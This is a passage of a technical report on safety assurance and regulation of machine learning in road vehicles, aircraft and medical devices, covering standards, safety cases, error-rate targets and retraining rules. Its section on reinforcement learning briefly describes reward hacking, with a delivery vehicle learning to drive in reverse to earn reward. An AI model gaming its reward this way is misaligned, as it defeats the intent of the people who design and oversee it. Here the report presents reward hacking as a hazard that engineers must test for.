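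ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out because the AI doesn't need to perceive its surroundings, such as AI used in an engine controller to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) therefore applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge.

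"PAS" stands for *publicly available specification*, which ISO uses when an industry needs a document quickly. Like a technical specification, a PAS requires less agreement than a full standard, and ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements that an assessor can check, but carmakers need not follow it unless a regulator or customer demands it.

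### The process in ISO/PAS 8800

The process starts after engineers have analysed the vehicle's hazards under the older standards and assigned safety requirements to the AI. Developers then turn these into more specific requirements for the model. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should base the new requirements on safety analyses, a definition of the possible inputs, and any insufficiencies found in operation. For a pedestrian detector, they might set a maximum miss rate for each distance and type of lighting.

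Developers engineer the data set much as they would a physical part. They analyse how gaps or wrong labels could lead to harm, write requirements for the data, and collect it. They then check whether the data meets the requirements and whether the requirements were the right ones. They choose an architecture, which may include a monitor or a second sensor, and test first the model and then the whole AI system. Finally, they write an *assurance argument*, which explains why this evidence shows that the AI is safe enough. After the sale, they collect data from the road, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and retrain and re-approve the model if necessary.

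The ISO document sets few detailed requirements for the process or the product because, according to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Developers must therefore justify their own targets.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. Take some invented numbers. If a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 100,000 hours, and one failure to brake in 100 million hours is acceptable, the system may fail in

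$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-5}} = 10^{-3},$$

or 1 in 1,000 of these encounters. To get from there to a miss rate per camera frame, engineers also need to know how strongly misses in neighbouring frames are correlated, and how often the driver would brake anyway. Without those figures, a target such as "93% of pedestrians detected" has no clear connection to how many people the car would hit.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. One concern is that a model may respond so slowly that the car steers too late.

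### Safety cases and AMLAS

The assurance argument for the AI is part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers begin with a main claim, such as "this emergency braking system is acceptably safe on country roads in daylight". They break it into smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians in time, it rarely brakes for anything else, and the brakes work. They keep splitting the claims until they can support each one directly with a test result, an analysis or a review.

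Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence under it. Weak evidence is harder to spot, because the tree can link a claim about fog to a test on sunny images that doesn't support it.

ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, but for ordinary software developers can largely build it from the standard's recommended methods. For learned components, researchers at the University of York published a procedure in 2021 called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

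1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in what setting.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** They specify data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and divide it into separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
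4. **Learning.** They train the model, record their design choices and check it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that had no influence on its development.
6. **Deployment.** They test it inside the whole system and keep a log of its errors.

Each stage ends with its own part of the argument. If a model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. The full procedure involves 34 documents or other pieces of evidence, including the data sets and the model.

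### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, the car brakes at full power.

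The team deliberately chose a very simple *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. It covers driving on country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

The hazard analysis covered both missed pedestrians and braking for no reason, or "ghost braking". Both can kill, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The team therefore added a second network, an autoencoder, to reject unfamiliar objects. It compresses the part of the image that contains the object and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK doesn't brake for an object if the reconstruction error is too large.

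The training images showed three simulated people. Engineers who had not helped develop the model then tested it on 208,884 images, most of which showed one of three other people: a businesswoman, a child or a male road worker.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
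| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The complete system, including the autoencoder, fails the requirement in the last row, although Borg and colleagues concluded that it met every requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but their results section applies a limit of 3%.

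The autoencoder removed 307 false detections within 80 m but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all closer than 50 m. In the paper's breakdown by pedestrian type, 2,546 of these were images of the road worker, probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later frames show, so one mistake could affect a whole encounter. The error log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's unreliability at close range, but not the road worker.

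In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK avoided hitting the road worker in all four encounters with him. The team also ran each of 13 scenarios with a cone, cube or other simple shape twice, using slightly different values the second time, and SMIRK never braked. Even if those 26 runs were independent, they would rule out only a ghost braking rate above about 11%.

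The safety case does not show that SMIRK would work on a real road. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the training images contained almost nothing a detector could mistake for a person. The team took the 93% target from an example in AMLAS and checked that it was workable in the simulator, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

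They also found that companies in the project were "highly reluctant to put their names anywhere" that might suggest liability. Legal discussions could have stalled the project, so the team largely removed the record of which partner had done what, which is the kind of record a licensed engineer's seal is meant to provide.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a reward that scores its behaviour, so engineers have no fixed data set to check. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six stages but replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Engineers apply the four data criteria to the simulator instead, for example by checking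 whether it accurately reproduces the vehicle's dynamics.

Engineers also have to look for *reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. Engineers therefore need to examine whole sequences of actions as well as individual decisions.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of runs, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of runs. It passed the general tests, but when the verification team started it close to the obstacle, it reached its destination in only 57.6% of runs and spent an average of 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones. Because it failed these two requirements, the team recommended returning to the data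 stage.

The general results are weaker than they look. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 runs, which is too close to the required 60% to show that the true rate meets it. The runs also averaged 16 steps in unsafe zones, which doesn't show that no run exceeded 20.

### Standards for the whole automated vehicle

UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product, whereas AMLAS produces the safety case for one component. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, but lets the developer choose its own tests and design methods. The standard lists many topics that the developer must consider, which helps to prevent omissions, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

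ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, combines the earlier ISO documents into a framework for automated driving systems. It mainly concerns levels 3 and 4 of automation, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025). At level 3 a person must take over when the system alerts them, and at level 4 the car can handle its stated conditions without anyone taking over. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems.

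Governments are now making safety cases a legal requirement. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after sale. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver and record safety data. According to a UN session report indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests.

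The two sets of rules have different legal effects:

- **UN Regulation 185** is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the new rules to take effect within about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, so the earliest date is late January 2027.
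- **Global Technical Regulation 26** also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct effect on a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. China is already drafting mandatory standards that build on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The US regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

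Work on a second phase began before the first had taken effect. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to steering, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan's concerns included the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash. Salay and colleagues had advised against end-to-end designs. The UK pointed out that some of the new requirements had no matching instructions for assessing them.

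### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Chen and colleagues note that developers have often written the safety case at the end of a project, and sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made. By then, a serious objection could delay a product the company has promised to sell.

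The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the main dangers.

Supporters of safety cases usually recommend independent review, which can catch mistakes that the developers overlook. For example, the published formulas in the delivery vehicle paper swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of runs. But SMIRK's safety case went through peer review with its two different limits in place, and the Nimrod's independent adviser approved its safety case without reading the reports properly. Reviewers need the time and expertise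 to check the evidence, and the authority to refuse approval.

Another remedy is to write doubts into the case. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For SMIRK, a defeater might be "the autoencoder may reject people in unfamiliar clothes". The team would then have had to explain the road worker results or retrain the autoencoder. A defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it, and Chen and colleagues say confirmation bias remains a problem even with this method.

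Developers can also tie claims to measurements that continue after the car is sold. UL 4600 calls these measurements *safety performance indicators*. For example, if a safety case assumes that the car comes dangerously close to a pedestrian less than once in 10,000 hours, the developer can count how often this happens. A higher rate shows that the assumption was wrong, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

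The European Commission presented research on early-warning indicators at the October meeting, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead best separated crashes from normal driving. It would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is promising, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms could still be false. The Commission has proposed adding early-warning indicators to the UN rules in the second phase.

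## How are aviation authorities approving machine learning?

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval before its design can carry passengers, whereas an American carmaker can sell a car with a new pedestrian detector without asking a regulator first. Aviation regulators therefore have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to approve a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is agreeing on the evidence with one applicant at a time. Both expect to rely partly on an industry standard that is behind schedule.

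### The draft industry standard

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that published the 2021 statement of concerns has been writing a standard to address them, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee hopes that both the FAA and EASA will accept the standard, as they already accept DO-178C. A manufacturer could then prepare one set of evidence about its neural network for both regulators.

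The draft applies to a *machine learning constituent*, which is one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run. For example, in a system that reads airport signs, the constituent would include the network and the code that prepares the camera images and decides whether several detections add up to a sign. Existing aviation standards still apply to everything outside the constituent.

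Developers go through six main steps:

1. They analyse the hazards of the whole system and assign a DAL, as they would for conventional equipment.
2. They write requirements for the constituent and decide how its parts fit together.
3. They collect and prepare data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
4. They design and train the model.
5. They check that the requirements were the right ones, and that the data and the trained model meet them.
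6. They install the model on the aircraft's computer, using DO-178C for the software and a companion standard, DO-254, for the hardware.

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one, perhaps by rounding its weights. This last step can introduce new errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking each piece of software or hardware separately cannot show that the converted network still behaves like the trained one, so developers have to test the network again once everything is connected.

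Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. The committee adds another V before it for the data and training, which makes a W. The added V ends with a tested model, and the conventional V ends with tested equipment.

Issue 1 covers only *offline supervised learning*, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers and then fix its weights before anyone uses it. It also applies only up to DAL C, the level for failures with major effects, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. If the hazard analysis calls for A or B, developers cannot use the standard. The committee says the cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology, and its members have not agreed on guidance for those levels. Issue 1 also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate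 subgroups are studying.

The committee has not kept to its timetable. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Reviewers also correct wording, so the number alone doesn't show how deeply they disagreed. EUROCAE held a public consultation that August and September, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. But in June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's page on the committee, *WG-114*, marked it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee expects to publish its worked examples only in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may have to do without them.

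### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA bases its approach on *learning assurance*, a framework that came out of a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, as Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported. Learning assurance is systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, such as wrong labels in the training data. The model must then meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and tolerate small disturbances. A detector that misses one sign in a thousand may be acceptable if its requirements allow that.

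EASA's second concept paper, a 283-page guidance document from March 2024, breaks learning assurance and related topics into objectives. The main ones concern:

- **Data:** Developers set requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling, and check the data against them. They also keep records that let an auditor trace a model back to the raw data.
- **Generalisation:** They put a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its training data, and support it with tests on independent data.
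- **Explainability:** Engineers and investigators need enough information to work out why a model behaved as it did. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations that they can use in the time available.

The generalisation objective is probably the hardest to meet. For large networks, mathematical bounds on error on new data are often so loose that they are almost useless to an assessor. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways to meet this objective and to check whether data is representative. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

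EASA also sorts AI into levels by how much people remain involved. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four:

| AI level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
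| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The DAL accounts for danger separately from these levels. A small drone that surveys farmland by itself could be Level 3 and do little harm if it fails, while a Level 1 display that misleads a pilot during landing could contribute to a crash. In its initial guidance, EASA accepts only offline supervised learning and excludes DAL A and B. Developers also cannot claim a lower DAL merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

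EASA has different rules for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without a full and independent check, but it may not need qualification if somebody does that check. This resembles the rule for licensed engineers, who may use AI for a design if they remain in responsible charge, except that EASA can also demand evidence about the tool.

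The proposed rules build on this guidance. Article 108 of the EU's AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules, rather than applying them directly to aircraft. EASA published its first proposal for doing this, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and 2 systems. The FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped develop it, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

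Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA also has to publish a second proposal, which will fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Developers can use the first proposal to prepare, but they cannot yet get approval under it.

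The proposal also covers *unsupervised learning*, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, as Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) noted. Issue 1 of the draft industry standard, ED-324, does not cover it, so developers of such systems would have to work out their own means of compliance with EASA.

EASA released a proposed third concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not involved. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap, but it is still guidance and does not approve any of these uses.

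### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and start with low-risk functions. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will at first approve only learned AI. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design and develop a system must remain accountable for it.

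When the rules don't settle a question about a new technology, the FAA can write an *issue paper*, which records the problem and how the applicant will resolve it. Collins Aerospace used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, a small neural network that replaces a slower algorithm for suggesting efficient cruising altitudes to pilots.

Collins deliberately chose a low-stakes function. It was rated DAL D, the level for failures with minor effects, because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always decides. A bad recommendation would usually waste fuel, and an airliner normally needs air traffic control clearance before changing altitude.

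Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design and purpose, including its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected it, and how it had trained the network;
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several of the FAA's minimum performance standards for aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax the requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

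Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning methods. The case supports this for a simple advisory system, but they don't report error rates or the number of test cases. The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance, but it doesn't approve the finished equipment for use in an aircraft. Collins could also check its network against the old algorithm, while developers of vision systems have no such algorithm to compare with.

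There is little sign of other approvals since. EASA has been handling early applications through special conditions and case-by-case reviews, so in practice its method is closer to the FAA's than its long guidance suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal EASA approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper lists only guidance, proposed rules and research among its recent work, with no approved product. The finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference that month included a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, though the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decision.

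The two regulators also have different concerns about ED-324. EASA has worried that it will arrive too late to support the new European rules, a concern that now looks reasonable. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the model they install. The agency wants requirements for the finished model's precision, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also wants to know how the model behaves outside its intended conditions and whether the data covers all valid inputs.

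The FAA has a good point, but neither careful development nor testing is enough alone for a trained network, so regulators will probably need evidence from both. If regulators cannot agree on the details, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice, which could make small projects uneconomic.

### From an aircraft safety target to an error rate

A regulator that evaluates the finished model needs to know how accurate the model must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works this out for an example system that warns pilots if they are about to enter a restricted area while taxiing. The system uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs in camera images.

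At the aircraft level, a failure of the warning counts as minor because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves. The target for such a failure is at most $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Engineers then divide this target among the possible causes using a fault tree diagram. The share for missed signs is $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for each taxi operation.

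The next question is how many chances the network gets. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, just over a second remains, which is enough for 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

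$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which reduces the probability of failure to about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In theory, a network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore meet the aircraft's safety target.

Developers also need enough test images to measure the miss rate accurately. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a larger difference. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of images:

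$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai chooses $\epsilon = 0.012$, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta = 0.001$. The developers then need at least 26,393 independent images. Halving $\epsilon$ would require four times as many. Pai suggests that the same formula could give the size of the training set, but this is doubtful because training adjusts the weights to fit the training images, so the network's error on them is too low to be a fair estimate.

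The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that misses are independent. Misses in neighbouring images tend to occur together, as they do for a pedestrian detector. If misses were independent, meeting a target a million times stricter, as for a catastrophic failure, would only require the network to reduce its miss rate from 12.4% to about 1.6% per image. Many networks could do that, so DAL A would not be a concern.

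Suppose the network misses 9% of images in normal conditions but every image of a dirt-covered sign, which the aircraft encounters on one taxi operation in 1,000. Its overall miss rate is about 9.1%, so it meets the 10% requirement. But the system misses a sign about once in 1,000 taxi operations, which is five times the permitted rate.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The independence assumption serves only to set requirements, and developers must then test the system with realistic sequences of images. Those tests answer the objection if they cover whole approaches to a sign as well as single images. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the $2 \times 10^{-4}$ limit, developers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. This requires a lot of taxiing but is feasible with several aircraft or a good simulator.

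The example also assumes that the camera works perfectly and that nothing else looks like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. Even so, the method gives a reason for the required miss rate, which SMIRK's 93% detection target lacked.

### Does a limit on criticality solve the problem?

Regulators and the standards committee limit neural networks to DAL C and below, where testing can provide much of the evidence. The table gives the usual targets for large aircraft and the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each with 95% confidence.

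| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 |
| C | Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion |

A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect the hours needed for DAL C in one year, with the network running in the background and not showing its answers to the pilots. The same fleet would need 100 years for DAL B and 10,000 for DAL A. The cap is therefore workable for an adviser like the one from Collins, because the required evidence can feasibly be collected and a mistake does little harm.

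However, a low level often depends on the pilot catching the system's mistakes, and pilots may check less carefully once they are used to a system that is usually right. Suppose a pilot overlooks one No Entry sign in 10,000 and the warning system misses two in 10,000. If these errors are independent, both miss the same sign about twice in 100 million. If pilots come to rely on the warning and overlook one sign in 100, that rises to twice in a million, which is a hundred times the risk, although the network hasn't changed. EASA recognises that people may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Issue 1 of ED-324 leaves out human factors, so developers will have to look elsewhere for ways to check that the pilot's role is realistic.

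The FAA hopes to extend machine learning to more critical functions as it gains experience with simple ones. Regulators and manufacturers will learn useful things from this, such as how to audit training data and which tests reveal the most errors. But years of good altitude advice from one network would be very weak evidence that another can land an airliner safely. Failures of the simple systems may also go unrecorded, since a pilot who ignores a poor suggestion has little reason to report it.

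The cap only postpones the problem for more critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues want machine learning to help helicopters detect unexpected obstacles and recalculate safe routes, where a mistake could be much more serious than wasted fuel. Level 3 systems pose an even harder problem, because there may be no pilot to catch the mistake. In some designs, a conventional monitor that reliably detects the network's mistakes might justify a lower DAL for the network. EUROCAE's list of planned documents includes one on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, but none specifically on DAL A or B.

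## What happens to an approval when the model is retrained?

A regulator approves a design based on evidence about that specific design. Machine learning teams improve their products by retraining them, sometimes several times a year, and each retrained model has new weights that the original evidence doesn't cover. Requiring a fresh approval for every version keeps known faults in service while the regulator reviews the fix, but if no version needs one, the original approval soon applies to a model that is no longer in use.

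Leaving the model alone isn't safe either, because a change in input data can make it worse. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US database of adverse events involving medical devices cannot capture this kind of gradual decline because it doesn't count as a reportable event.

### How a more accurate model can be more dangerous

Suppose a carmaker tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. It then retrains the detector with many new images, mostly taken in daylight, and repeats the test.

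| Test images | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 by day | 270 (3%) | 135 (1.5%) |
| 1,000 at night | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| All 10,000 | 320 (3.2%) | 235 (2.35%) |

The new model is more accurate overall but misses twice as many pedestrians at night. A taxi that meets half its pedestrians after dark would miss 5.75% of all the pedestrians it meets with the new model, compared with 4% with the old one.

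Engineers call this kind of loss a *regression*. It can happen because training reduces the average error, so gains on thousands of daytime images can outweigh the harm to a few hundred others. Ordinary software regresses too, but programmers can often see which functions a change affects and concentrate their tests there. After retraining, any of the weights may be different, so the team has to test everything again.

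Afdideh and colleagues added records from a second hospital to the training data for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new version detected fewer sepsis cases, 70.2% compared with 72.3% before, but correctly cleared more patients without sepsis, 95.0% compared with 93.3%. If one patient in ten had sepsis, overall accuracy would have risen from 91.2% to 92.5%.

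A common summary measure of how well a model separates the two groups stayed at 0.922. The model had probably just become less likely to raise the alarm, which a lower threshold might have fixed. The team's monitoring software sent this version for clinical review because sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, had fallen more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's. Yet the software approved the next version, even though it detected only 69.7% of real cases.

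### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators accept only models with fixed weights for now, so a manufacturer that trains a better version has to get it approved as a design change.

A network may need new evidence even if its weights haven't changed. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a manufacturer that moves a network to a different processor must carry out an *impact analysis* to identify which assurance objectives the change could affect, then reassess them. The earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically. This keeps every installed version matched to its evidence but makes repairs slow. The delay matters little for a system that advises on cruising altitude, but much more for a helicopter's obstacle detector that has just missed a new kind of mast.

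Carmakers send out updates far more often. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021 and applies in the EU and Japan but not the United States, requires them to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need the approval authority to extend the approval first. The manufacturer must also record which software each vehicle has. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

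Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage updates, while other UN rules set the performance tests. The pedestrian tests for emergency braking in UN Regulation 152 are done in daylight, so the retrained detector in the table could pass them despite missing twice as many people at night.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, generally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

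The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner. It also states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.
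2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

One of the FDA's examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones here are invented. The original model detects 900 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, a sensitivity of 90%. The retrained model must give significantly fewer false alarms, and the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity has fallen by less than 2 percentage points.

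Suppose the retrained model detects 20 emergencies that the original missed, but misses 25 that the original detected. Its sensitivity is 0.5 points lower. With $g$ detections gained, $l$ lost and $n$ emergencies in total, the lower confidence limit for the change is about

$$\frac{g-l}{n} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{g+l-(g-l)^2/n}}{n} = -0.016,$$

or a loss of 1.6 points. If the false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer can update the labelling, tell users and release the new model. With only 200 emergencies and the same proportions, the limit would be a loss of 3 points, and the model would fail.

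A retrained model can pass and still perform worse than the one it replaces. If the 25 newly missed emergencies were all in patients with pacemakers, the new model would be much worse for them. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to consider subgroups such as age, sex and severity of disease, and to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. If each version were compared only with the previous one, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

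The plan allows only the changes and methods it describes. In the FDA's example, a retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan included no tests for predictions. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can have the device seized.

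### A real update, and how many plans exist

IMVARIA, a US company, used its plan to update Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if any of these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with company authors, tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

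The two versions agreed on 290 patients. The published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of the other ten and version 1 was right about two. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, which could easily be chance. The plan required the company only to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, a generous allowance for a test that detects fewer than half of cases. The company reused the patients from version 1's main study, which makes the comparison fair. But if developers keep choosing new versions by their results on the same patients, those results will gradually become too optimistic.

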